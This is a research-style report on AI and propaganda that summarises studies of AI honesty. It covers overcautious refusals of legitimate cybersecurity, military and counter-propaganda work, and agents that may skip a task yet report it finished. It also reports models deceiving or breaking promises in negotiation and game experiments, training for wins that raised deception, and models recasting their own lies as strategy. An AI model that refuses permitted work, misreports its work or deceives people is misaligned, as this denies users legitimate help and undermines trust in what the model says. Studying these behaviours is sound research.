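In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied haggling between a buyer and a seller over a cheap item, such as a kilogram of rice. Each side has a private limit beyond which a deal would lose it money. In each of up to six rounds, both send a message and a price. If the buyer's price reaches the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise, they get nothing. In some trials, one side knew both limits and the other knew only its own.

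A judge model rated the honesty of the better-informed side from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). All five off-the-shelf models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for statements that are technically true but misleading. Misleading the other side did not get them better deals. When a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller knew both sides' price limits, it took 29% of the available gain and the uninformed buyer took 70%. The uninformed side opened with ambitious offers, usually past the other side's real limit, and the informed side conceded too much.

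A third design measures how much an agent loses by being honest. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents choose among four rooms. Three contain food and the fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. An agent alone in a food room scores 2, two who share one score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. Only one agent knows which room is deadly. If it warns the others and they all listen, four agents have to fit into three rooms, which makes it harder for the informed agent to get one to itself.

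Eight of the most advanced models took turns as the informed agent in 392 games. The informed agent got a food room to itself 91% of the time, and this varied little with how honest it was. One reason is that the other agents often ignored honest warnings. When the informed agent named the death room, at least one other agent still entered it in 81% of games, compared with 95% of the remaining games. Agents that openly doubted an honest warning entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those that did not.

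The honest agent did worse once the others believed it. Casey and colleagues also tested the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, before and after adjusting its internal activity to make it more honest. At the strongest setting, its deception rate fell from 86% to 0%, and the share of games in which any other agent entered the death room fell from 92% to 0%. But the model got a room to itself in only 27% of games, down from 80%. The other agents in this test were quicker to act and less sceptical, so honesty might be less of a disadvantage elsewhere. The honest agent lost points here by protecting the group, but for a public agency that protection could be the whole aim.

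### What competition selects for

A tactic can spread through competition without being the reason anyone wins. Researchers can show that competition selects for deception by finding that agents deceive more after learning from their results. To show that deception causes the wins, they have to separate its effect from the effects of everything else the agents learned.

In Ying and colleagues' main experiment, each agent reviewed one bidding session and rewrote its own instructions. Among agents given no guidance about honesty, the win rate and the share of turns containing deception then rose for all six models. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and its share of deceptive turns rose from 64% to 78%. The agents' notes indicate that some of the deception was deliberate, since Gemini explicitly chose it in 80% of turns.

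Other agents were told to improve by honest means, and some of them also won often. Gemini won every contest. But the auditor found deception in about 40% of these agents' turns. Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as a sign that honest agents need more elaborate rhetoric, but they were counting deceptive claims. The experiment therefore had no truly honest bidder.

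Ying and colleagues also found that deceptive strategies carried over to new tasks better than honest ones. They took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Qwen won all nine with a strategy that encouraged deception and about six (67%) with one that encouraged honesty. They call deception "evolutionarily stable", meaning that no rival strategy could displace it once it was common, but a single round of revision cannot establish that.

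Training for profit had a similar effect in the bargaining study. Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, only for its share of the gain from each deal. Training it as a buyer moved prices in its favour by about 45% of the available gain and lowered its honesty score by 0.35. Training it as a seller moved prices in its favour by 35% to 47% and lowered the score by up to 0.72.

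The researchers then trained one model to play both roles against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour, but more negotiations failed, and the total gain to both sides fell by up to 14% of what was available. If every side trains its agents this way, they can all end up worse off than with the untrained model.

Some of the extra profit came from tougher offers rather than lying. When the researchers blocked messages and left only the price offers, the trained buyer's advantage almost disappeared, so it had depended on what the buyer wrote. The trained seller kept its price advantage without any messages, which means its tougher offers produced that advantage. The seller also closed far fewer deals, 2.5% instead of 63% in one condition.

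El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, brought the question closest to propaganda. They had two small open-weight models write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts, with instructions to stay truthful. Twenty simulated readers chose between two versions of each message, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. Their headline results are that:

- a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing;
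- a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation;
- a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

The first two pairs combine figures from different models or training methods. The next table gives matched comparisons, using the method that also trained the models to predict readers' comments.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | Messages with false or misleading claims before training | After training |
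|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The false claims increased in five of the six cases but remained rare, so they cannot explain most of the wins. The clearest example is Qwen's posts, where the share containing disinformation rose by 3.1 percentage points after training. Even if each additional false post had turned an even chance into a certain win, together they would have added only about 1.6 points to Qwen's win rate, which rose by 7.5. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation gives less than 0.2 points of a 5.9-point rise. Both estimates assume that GPT-4o caught most of the false claims, which it may not have done.

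Removing the extra false claims would therefore probably have done little harm to these models' results, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Its sales pitches improved for real people as well as simulated readers, with people preferring the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

A campaign that trains its model on clicks or votes can make the model less truthful without intending to, even if the lies gain the campaign very little. The campaign would have to measure accuracy separately to notice.

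### Models that are supposed to be honest

Several of the models in these experiments come from companies that publish rules against deception. *Four Bridges* reports the widest range of results. As the informed agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the other agents in 6% of its games and GPT-5.6 Sol in 90%. Claude Sonnet 5 deceived them in 59% of its games, and Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every game. The rates depended more on the model than on the company, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's more capable models were no more honest than their smaller ones.

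These figures depend on a broad definition of deception. Casey and colleagues counted an informed agent as deceptive if it kept silent while others planned to enter the death room, which is mostly what Grok did. The two larger Claude models usually went further and suggested the death room to another agent. But the judges classified the informed agent as making a false statement about a room's safety or its own knowledge in only one of the 392 games. A rule against false statements would therefore have changed very little here, though much of what the Claude models did would have broken a rule against misleading others.

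The researchers also told the agents to maximise their scores and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret. A model could reasonably treat silence as part of the game, and might behave differently if real people were at risk. But when the researchers told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5's result changed much, from 100% to 76%.

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write product listings in competition with other merchants in a simulated online market. Although told to be honest, the models invented features in 63% to 80% of listings. A similar instruction kept GPT-4o mostly accurate in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments. The studies used different models and measures, and a single invention was enough to count a listing as false. Still, an instruction that works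 in a conversation may fail when the model is trying to win a sale.

An owner cannot rely on asking the model whether it lied. In Ying and colleagues' study, agents without guidance recognised all their own deceptions when they reviewed their bids. After the researchers encouraged deception, Gemini failed to recognise 33% of its deceptions and Qwen 30%. Both models tended to redescribe these deceptions as legitimate strategy.

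### Meeting the same agents again

The contests so far gave the victims little chance to respond. When agents meet repeatedly, a liar risks losing future deals, but only if the others notice the lie and act on it.

AI models often break promises when there are no later rounds in which it could count against them. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public promises to nine models in one-off games, and the models broke them in 56.6% of cases. In a companion study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, the agents planned privately, announced a move publicly and then chose what to do. They then saw everyone's choices and rated how much they trusted each other.

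Repetition alone did not reliably make agents honest. In one game, the diner's dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each diner gains by ordering an expensive meal at the others' expense. In groups made up only of Claude Opus 4.6, the agents broke all their promises in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% throughout. In another game, where one agent has to accept a loss for everyone's benefit, the share of promises GPT-5.2 broke rose over time from 10% to over 30%.

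Honest agents did not always cooperate. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they soon began announcing truthfully that they would order the expensive meal, and they kept doing so. They came to trust each other more, but their payoffs did not rise. Groups of Llama 4 Maverick agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and all of them earned more.

Llama did badly in mixed groups. One Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 points per round while they earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62, and it never recovered over the ten rounds. Shi and colleagues explain that Llama seemed to treat the others' announcements as commitments. Its weakness was that it believed them, but an agent that never lies can still check everything its opponent tells it.

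### Punishment and choice of partner

In the diner's dilemma, an agent that orders an expensive meal in retaliation hurts the honest diners as well as the cheat. Diplomacy allows more precise punishment. Kramár and colleagues tested two responses to broken contracts. One group of agents refused all further contracts with the offender, which greatly reduced the offender's advantage and sometimes reversed it. Another group kept its own contracts but began choosing moves by this rule:

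*value of a move = own chance of winning − offender's chance of winning*

When most players punished offenders in this way, contract-breakers won less often than the players who kept their word.

The researchers then designed a smarter contract-breaker, which waited until it expected a large gain from betrayal and its victims were too weak to retaliate. Its best strategy against six punishing agents was to honour 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts, and it won only 1.0% to 1.7% more often than they did. In games where it betrayed someone, the betrayal came on average around turn 82 of about 101 or turn 93 of about 110, depending on the negotiation rules.

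Punishment made nearly all communication truthful, but the last betrayal was still profitable. Punishing also lowers the punisher's own payoff, so agents that keep learning may stop doing it.

Language models also used early honesty to set up later deception in simulated nuclear crises. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, ran 21 games between three models, which could signal one action and take another. In the games without a deadline, Claude almost always did what it had signalled while the stakes were low. Once the conflict escalated, it repeatedly went further than it had signalled, and its opponents were slow to adjust.

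GPT-5.2 usually did what it said it would in these games and avoided escalation. Opponents learned how far they could push it and gradually defeated it. Honesty may not explain these losses, because GPT-5.2 was also passive and Payne did not test the two traits separately. A truthful player could have announced that it would retaliate and then done so. Under deadlines, GPT-5.2 instead escalated suddenly, and in one game Gemini misjudged it disastrously because of its reputation for restraint.

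Markets offer another kind of punishment, because customers can go elsewhere. In the market that Yang and colleagues simulated, the platform could not check whether a listing was true and saw only customers' complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowered a merchant's rating by:

*penalty = c × (1 + 3.6 × rating) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)*

Here *c* sets the overall severity and the rating runs from 0 to 1. A complaint rate below 7.5% carries no penalty, which protects honest merchants from occasional mistaken complaints. For the same excess of complaints, a merchant with a perfect rating loses 4.6 times as much as one with a rating of zero. Trusted sellers lose more because buyers examine their claims less closely, so each complaint probably reflects more undetected lies.

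The AI merchants fabricated claims freely when lying had no effect on their ratings, and much less when it lost them sales. The penalty changed their behaviour through a short note that the system added after a rating fell, telling them to reconsider what might have caused the drop. Stating the rule in advance did not produce the same self-correcting reasoning. A system that punishes lies may therefore also have to make the link between the lie and the penalty obvious to the model.

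*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which an expert seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Repeated dealings did not make dishonest sellers more honest, and reputation had mixed effects. The AI customers bought when prices were low enough, without considering what the seller stood to gain from cheating them. Changing the sellers' goals worked better, and sellers told to care about fairness or everyone's total benefit were almost never dishonest.

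*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to get AI models to cooperate, though it did not measure honesty. All the models acted selfishly in one-off games. Playing repeatedly with the same partner helped, but cooperation fell drastically when partners changed. The most effective methods were contracts that tied payments to each player's actions and a trusted mediator that could act on the players' behalf. When the researchers simulated a population in which more successful models became more common, cooperation increased under these methods, which suggests that competition can favour cooperation if the rules reward it.

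Just knowing that someone in the group has inside information can help. In a second version of *Four Bridges*, Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew where the death room was, without saying which agent. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. The agents also believed honest warnings much more often. When the informed agent was honest, someone entered the death room in only 1 of 229 games, compared with 88% of such games in the first version.

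Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 mostly continued to deceive. The extra questions also led to more outright lies, with false statements in 42 games instead of one. Grok lied in 28 of those games, and in nearly all 42 the informed agent denied knowing anything when another agent asked.

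## How review, speed limits and refusals slow the defending side

The agents in these games could reply to each other immediately, without anyone's approval. A government's AI can seldom do that, because an official may have to sign off on each message, a lawyer may have to read it, and the model may refuse to help. These constraints are separate from a ban on lying, and may weaken a defender more than the ban does.

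### What a limit on speed and length did to an AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In its main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 top competitive debaters, who had each reached at least the semifinals of a leading international tournament. They chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research, and earned bonuses for good results. The AI still moved opinion 6.0 points further than they did.

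The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. After the coaching, the AI led by 4.1 points. In the same experiment, the researchers held some of the AI persuaders to the debaters' pace, with a target of 51 words per message and a 92-second wait. Normally the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. At human pace its lead fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

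The slowed AI still moved opinion by nearly 10 points, compared with about 14 for the unrestricted AI, so the limits removed about 30% of the effect. The truth constraint removed about 15% of GPT-4o's effect when it argued against conspiracy theories. These two percentages are only roughly comparable because the subjects and models differed.

The experiment involved no human review, so it is only an analogy for it. It also limited length and speed together, so their effects can't be separated. Length probably mattered more, since the slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims seems to drive persuasion. Requiring a person to write every reply would impose both limits, while requiring a person only to approve each reply would just add delay, because an official can approve a 294-word reply as well as a 51-word one.

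Having an official check each reply could delay it long enough to end the conversation. The unrestricted AI made nearly six checkable claims per reply. If an official needed a minute to check each one, a reply would take nearly six minutes, and the platform in the experiment closed any conversation after four minutes of silence. Participants talked to the slowed AI for as many turns as to the fast one, but they were paid to take part. Someone who opens a ministry's chatbot out of curiosity may leave sooner.

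Review also lets someone catch false claims before publication, which is necessary if audiences can't catch them. In the experiment, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Delays between detection and publication

Holding conversations is only part of a counter-propaganda office's work. AI can speed up every step, but each has its own source of delay.

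| Step | What an AI can do | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Scan posts for a spreading story or coordinated accounts | Privacy law and limits on monitoring citizens |
| Verify | Search sources and compare images | Facts that nobody has established, or that officials keep classified |
| Draft | Write a correction in a dozen languages | Refusals, if the material contains slurs, threats or propaganda |
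| Approve | Mark doubtful claims for the reviewer | Queues, legal review and multiple signatures |
| Publish | Post the correction and answer replies | Platform rules, or a fresh approval for every answer |

In the paper that reconstructed the Bondi Junction case, van Diggelen and colleagues draw on two workshops with ten experts in Adelaide in May 2024 to propose putting human control where mistakes would do most harm. The researchers rate detecting hostile accounts, banning users and removing posts as high risk, because a false alarm can silence an innocent person. They rate slowing a post's spread or offering an alternative account of events as medium risk. They recommend using the medium-risk measures first and banning users or removing posts only when absolutely necessary. These ratings are initial judgments, but they imply that waiting for an official's approval is more worthwhile before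 a ban than before a factual reply.

Requiring an official's approval does not guarantee human control, however. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that people easily accept a machine's advice without noticing what it overlooked, or whether it examined some groups more closely than others. They want the AI's explanations to make reviewers think critically instead of persuading them that the AI is right. Such review takes time, and they expect defenders to need a large human workforce even with AI. If officials click "approve" every few seconds, the review still causes some delay but provides little protection.

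Approval in the US military reportedly takes much longer. According to NDU Press (2018), a brigadier general or lower-ranking officer could approve a planned air strike in the campaign against ISIS, but dropping leaflets required a major general's approval, and any information operation on the internet or social media required approval at Pentagon level. In Government Executive's *Should The U.S. Have a Secretary For Influence Operations?* (2020), a speaker complained that officials spend four to six weeks arguing about a message, and by then it is too late. A former Pentagon spokesman told Task & Purpose that getting several people to sign off on a statement sometimes took hours or days.

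Small Wars Journal's *What Strategy Demands from Influence Practitioners* (2026) opens with an imagined scenario in which an operator's truthful exposé has waited more than 72 hours for legal review, while a deepfake of an allied commander committing a war crime has drawn three million views. The article blames much of the red tape on "phantom doctrine", requirements that staff officers take from old pamphlets although no policy imposes them. The military could drop these requirements without giving up any ethical rule. The accounts in this section all come from people who want faster decisions, and none measures a typical delay.

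Better measurements come from Community Notes, a system on X in which volunteers propose short corrections to posts. A note becomes visible only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) had an AI write 1,614 notes over three months and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X let the AI start on a post only after enough users had flagged it. Where a post received both kinds of note, the human one came first 66% of the time. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, and the human notes 51.

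Raters preferred the AI's notes, by about 10 percentage points among political centrists, but only 13% of those notes became visible, compared with 18% of the human notes. The AI started late, and Li and Bakker explain that late notes collect fewer ratings, which lowers their scores in X's algorithm.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI-written notes revised with human feedback took longer to reach consensus and attracted fewer raters than other notes. Only 1.8% of them reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of notes written by people. But about three-quarters of the posts that the revised notes addressed had no other kind of note, so these posts may have been more obscure or harder to correct.

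AI still helped when people had to approve its work. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), AI writers supported 86% growth in the notes that X showed widely, mostly on posts for which no person had proposed a note. Volunteers still rated every note, so their time is the scarce resource.

How much a delay costs depends on how fast the false story spreads. Suppose half the people who will ever see it do so in the first six hours, half of the rest in the next six, and so on. A correction published after *t* hours is in time for this share of them:

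*share reached in time = 0.5^(t/6)*

After 12 hours the share is 25%, and after 72 hours it is almost zero. With these invented numbers, a delay of 83 minutes would reduce a correction's total effect by 15%, as much as the truth constraint did in the conspiracy experiments. This calculation overstates the loss, because a correction can also work on people who have already seen the lie, if the defender can find them. A day's delay also matters little for a story that circulates for months.

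### Answering before the facts are settled

Faster approval does not help if nobody yet knows what happened. A conspiracy theorist can invent an explanation at once, while an honest AI may have few facts to offer in response. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied this problem after two shootings. The first experiment took place 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. The second took place 6 to 8 days after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when somewhat more was known.

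The analysis covered 472 Americans with conspiratorial views about the Trump shooting and 1,042 with such views about Kirk's murder. Half of each sample talked to a Gemini model that tried to change their minds with evidence. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts, and the rest debated with the AI whether cats or dogs make better companions. Compared with the pet debate, the debunking conversation lowered participants' belief in their own theories by 7.0 points in the Trump sample and 7.5 in the Kirk sample.

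The AI partly compensated for the lack of facts by changing its approach. After the Trump shooting, it devoted a smaller share of its sentences to evidence and reasoning than it did in conversations about old conspiracy theories. It more often pointed out how little anyone knew, asked what would count as evidence, and told people to rely on credible sources. The conversation did not increase trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting, perhaps because there was hardly any official explanation. It raised trust in the official explanation of Kirk's murder by 5.1 points.

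The fact list is a closer test of prior approval than the slowed AI, because officials can check a list once and publish it unchanged. The list lowered belief by only about 1 point more than the debate about pets did. An agency that could publish only fixed text would therefore have lowered belief by 5.6 points less than one using AI conversations in the first experiment, and 6.5 points less in the second. Part of that gap may come from the extra attention a conversation demands.

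Officials could avoid both fixed text and waiting for each reply to be reviewed by approving the limits of a conversation in advance. A Small Wars Journal article proposes this for military operators, who would act freely within set boundaries instead of requesting permission each time. For a chatbot, officials might approve a list of facts and forbidden subjects every few hours and check a sample of conversations afterwards.

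In the second experiment, the AI made a serious error by telling people in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered. This was probably because the model's training data ended before his death. An instruction to be truthful doesn't prevent such errors, since the false answer is consistent with the training data. A reviewer would have caught the error, and an up-to-date list of facts might have prevented it. If a ministry's chatbot made the same mistake in public, opponents could use screenshots as evidence of a cover-up.

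The experiments also began days after each event, whereas the abuse of the student in the Bondi Junction case lasted about 14 hours. The experiments therefore did not test what an AI could achieve on the first afternoon. Costello and colleagues add that some unfolding events may involve real conspiracies. In those cases, a model that recommends patience could help the conspirators, at least until evidence appears.

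Debunking early might make people more resistant to the next rumour, but the evidence is mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, a second gunman was found near Trump. People who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the incident would stay hidden from most people. In the Kirk experiment, talking to the AI made no detectable difference to beliefs about a later mass shooting at a church.

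### When the model refuses defensive work

Developers train models to avoid slurs, threats and lies, but analysts of propaganda have to handle all three. Most measurements of refusals come from other fields, so it is uncertain how much refusals slow counter-propaganda work. In one of the closest studies, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), researchers asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on social issues. The models sometimes refused, and did so inconsistently. One alternative they offered was a paraphrase without the demeaning language, which is of little use to an analyst who needs the exact wording. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models also refused to edit some social media posts on contested topics.

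Defenders may also want to practise against a simulated opponent. In *IO Factory* (2026), Olejnik, Dong and colleagues built a simulated social network with up to 100,000 agents. Some agents run an influence campaign from public accounts, following private guidance from a manager that never posts. Others play the civilians who see the posts. The researchers measure the campaign's effect by rerunning the simulation without it and comparing the civilians' beliefs. The work shows that refusals do not rule out such exercises, though the measurements apply only inside the simulation.

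A model can also spoil an exercise without openly refusing. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) notes that the messages a model writes may not express the position it was assigned. In the earlier conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote. A team that trained against GPT-5.2 would often face an opponent making the team's own case, and could become overconfident.

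Refusals of military questions offer a comparison, though most of the questions do not concern propaganda. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 legitimate questions written by US Army veterans, in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% of them, Claude 4.5 Opus 39.2% and GPT-5.2 only 4.2%. The veterans deliberately wrote questions that models were likely to refuse, so these rates do not represent ordinary use. The researchers' company sells military models, so it benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable.

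*WARBENCH* (2026) found much lower refusal rates on military decisions: 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, 10.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18.4% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Claude refused least of the three and scored highest for complying with the law when it did answer, so refusing more did not go with better judgment. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military doctrine, words such as "engage" seemed to trigger refusals in some smaller models even when the question concerned lawful conduct.

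The most detailed evidence from real work comes from cybersecurity. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague or evasive answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading activity logs. They also refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

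Models refused more often when users explained that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed the explanation from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such statements because attackers often make them falsely. A propaganda analyst who writes "I work for the foreign ministry" could have the same problem, though nobody tested that.

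If a model refuses a person's request, they can rephrase it or try another model, which may take only a minute. An AI agent working alone may instead skip the task and report that it has finished. Attackers can avoid refusals by choosing an unrestricted model. A ministry can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, if its security rules allow that and the model is good enough.

### Access for vetted defenders

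Developers have begun to relax refusals for users whose identity they have checked. OpenAI launched such a programme for cybersecurity in February 2026, which it describes in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less when vetted users ask for defensive help. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and was starting to focus more on who may use its models than on what the models may do.

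Approved defenders get fewer refusals from GPT-5.5 when they analyse malicious software, look for vulnerabilities or test repairs. OpenAI still blocks requests to steal passwords or break into other people's systems, and requires stronger account security to stop outsiders from taking over a defender's access. In June it let approved security companies use the model in services for their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Organisations too small to go through vetting themselves can therefore benefit too.

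*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging the request instead of the person. A developer would weigh how much an answer would contribute to an attack, and how harmful that attack could be, against the answer's value to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. The developer would also consider how technically difficult the task is. Applied to propaganda, this framework would favour translating a leaflet or identifying its themes over writing a thousand new versions.

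OpenAI's programme covers cybersecurity, and vetting would be harder to apply to influence work. A company testing a customer's network has the customer's permission, but a ministry has no such permission from the public it wants to persuade. An identity check would also not have stopped the Pentagon's secret vaccine campaign in the Philippines, because the Pentagon would presumably have passed it.

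## What state campaigns have gained from AI

While defenders wait for approvals and vetting, state propagandists have been using the same commercial models, and they have no rules of their own against lying or hiding who they are. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether the campaigns influence public opinion. Judging a campaign therefore requires separating its output, the amount of material it makes, from its reach and its effect on opinion. AI companies can observe output directly because operators type their requests into the companies' systems. The companies have only partial information about reach, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not measure persuasion in any of the campaign reports they published in 2026.

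### Five campaigns from 2026

Both companies grade reach on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. In Category One, a campaign stays on a single platform and nobody outside it picks up the material. In higher categories, it has spread to more platforms and a wider public.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against American data centres. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) covers a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic.

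| Campaign | Actor and aim | What the AI did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Probably a private Chinese company working for provincial governments, trying to turn Americans against AI data centres | Wrote comments and made images for fake American accounts | Category One, with little or no engagement |
| International Burke Institute | Operators in Russia, praising Russia and criticising the West | Wrote social media posts that promoted the institute | Low Category Three; its Telegram channels mostly had 10,000–20,000 followers each |
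| "Bogus Bylines" | Operators in Iran, placing articles about the US-Iran conflict | Improved articles by seven invented journalists and wrote pitches to editors | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers |
| Radio Lengo Songo | A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, promoting Russia and attacking France | Wrote scripts, posts, briefings and staff contracts | Category Four, with daily FM broadcasts |
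| "Dark Clark" | Operators in Russia, mainly trying to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America | Mostly wrote internal reports, and helped forge some leaks | Category Five |

The campaign with the widest reach used AI for very little of what it published. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Dark Clark operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. They also ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, and recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of the centre's published material seemed to be these employees' own research. The operators did use ChatGPT to help produce fake leaked documents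 and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting falsehoods spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials publicly denied them.

The Chinese campaign, which used AI for its comments and images, stayed in Category One. Five cases are not enough to establish that AI-written material spreads less well, especially since an operation that can hire local researchers probably also has more money, better contacts and more experience.

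AI also contributed little to the radio station's rating. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017, so it had an audience before its operator started using Claude. The Category Four rating is based on daily broadcasts, Telegram channels and pickup by local news outlets, not on a count of listeners.

All five campaigns hid who was behind them, but some relied on false claims more than others. The Chinese operators posted links to legitimate news stories about rising electricity prices, a real concern for Americans. They deceived people mainly by using accounts that posed as Americans, so a rule against covert personas would have blocked nearly all of this material, while a rule against false claims would have blocked little of it.

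The Burke Institute depended much more on false claims. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it credited to the wrong people. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. Jessica Brandt reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. The institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings but did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners.

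### More material without many more readers

The largest output in Anthropic's report came from a commercial operation. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and found no evidence that a government directed the work. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X promoted them. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and adapted real journalism for different countries, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions. Most of the material attracted little observable engagement, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

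State campaigns also use AI for administrative work. The operator in Bangui used Claude to write job descriptions, score employees' articles and recommend whom to dismiss. Iranian state institutions used it for doctrine manuals, lists of targets and plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic estimates that work of this kind would otherwise need a staffed programme office. A propaganda agency can therefore gain a good deal from AI even if it reaches no more readers, because it can do the same work with fewer people.

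Finding an audience is harder to automate. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI increased the volume of content and improved translations, but did not solve the problem of getting content in front of people credibly. Anthropic's cases two years later fit his account, since the campaigns that reached the most real people used state media, including FM and shortwave radio, satellite broadcasts and global television.

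Russian state outlets have built AI into their existing operations. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian-language articles, which several outlets then repeated so that each story looked independently confirmed. An employee of another state outlet used it to write captions and voiceover scripts, and at least one item went on air. Anthropic could match only some of Claude's output to published material, and could not tell what share of the outlets' work involved Claude. One matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views.

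Researchers disagree about whether propagandists use AI mainly to produce more content or better content. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reports that researchers had expected AI to make campaigns more sophisticated, but that it has instead increased their speed and scale. Two Six Technologies, a company that sells such analysis, studied pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. It concluded that the accounts were not posting more and were probably using AI to improve quality. Both findings can be true, because *Cheap Tricks* examined campaigns known to use AI, while the company inferred AI use from the behaviour of suspicious accounts.

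### Why small reach is weak evidence of small effect

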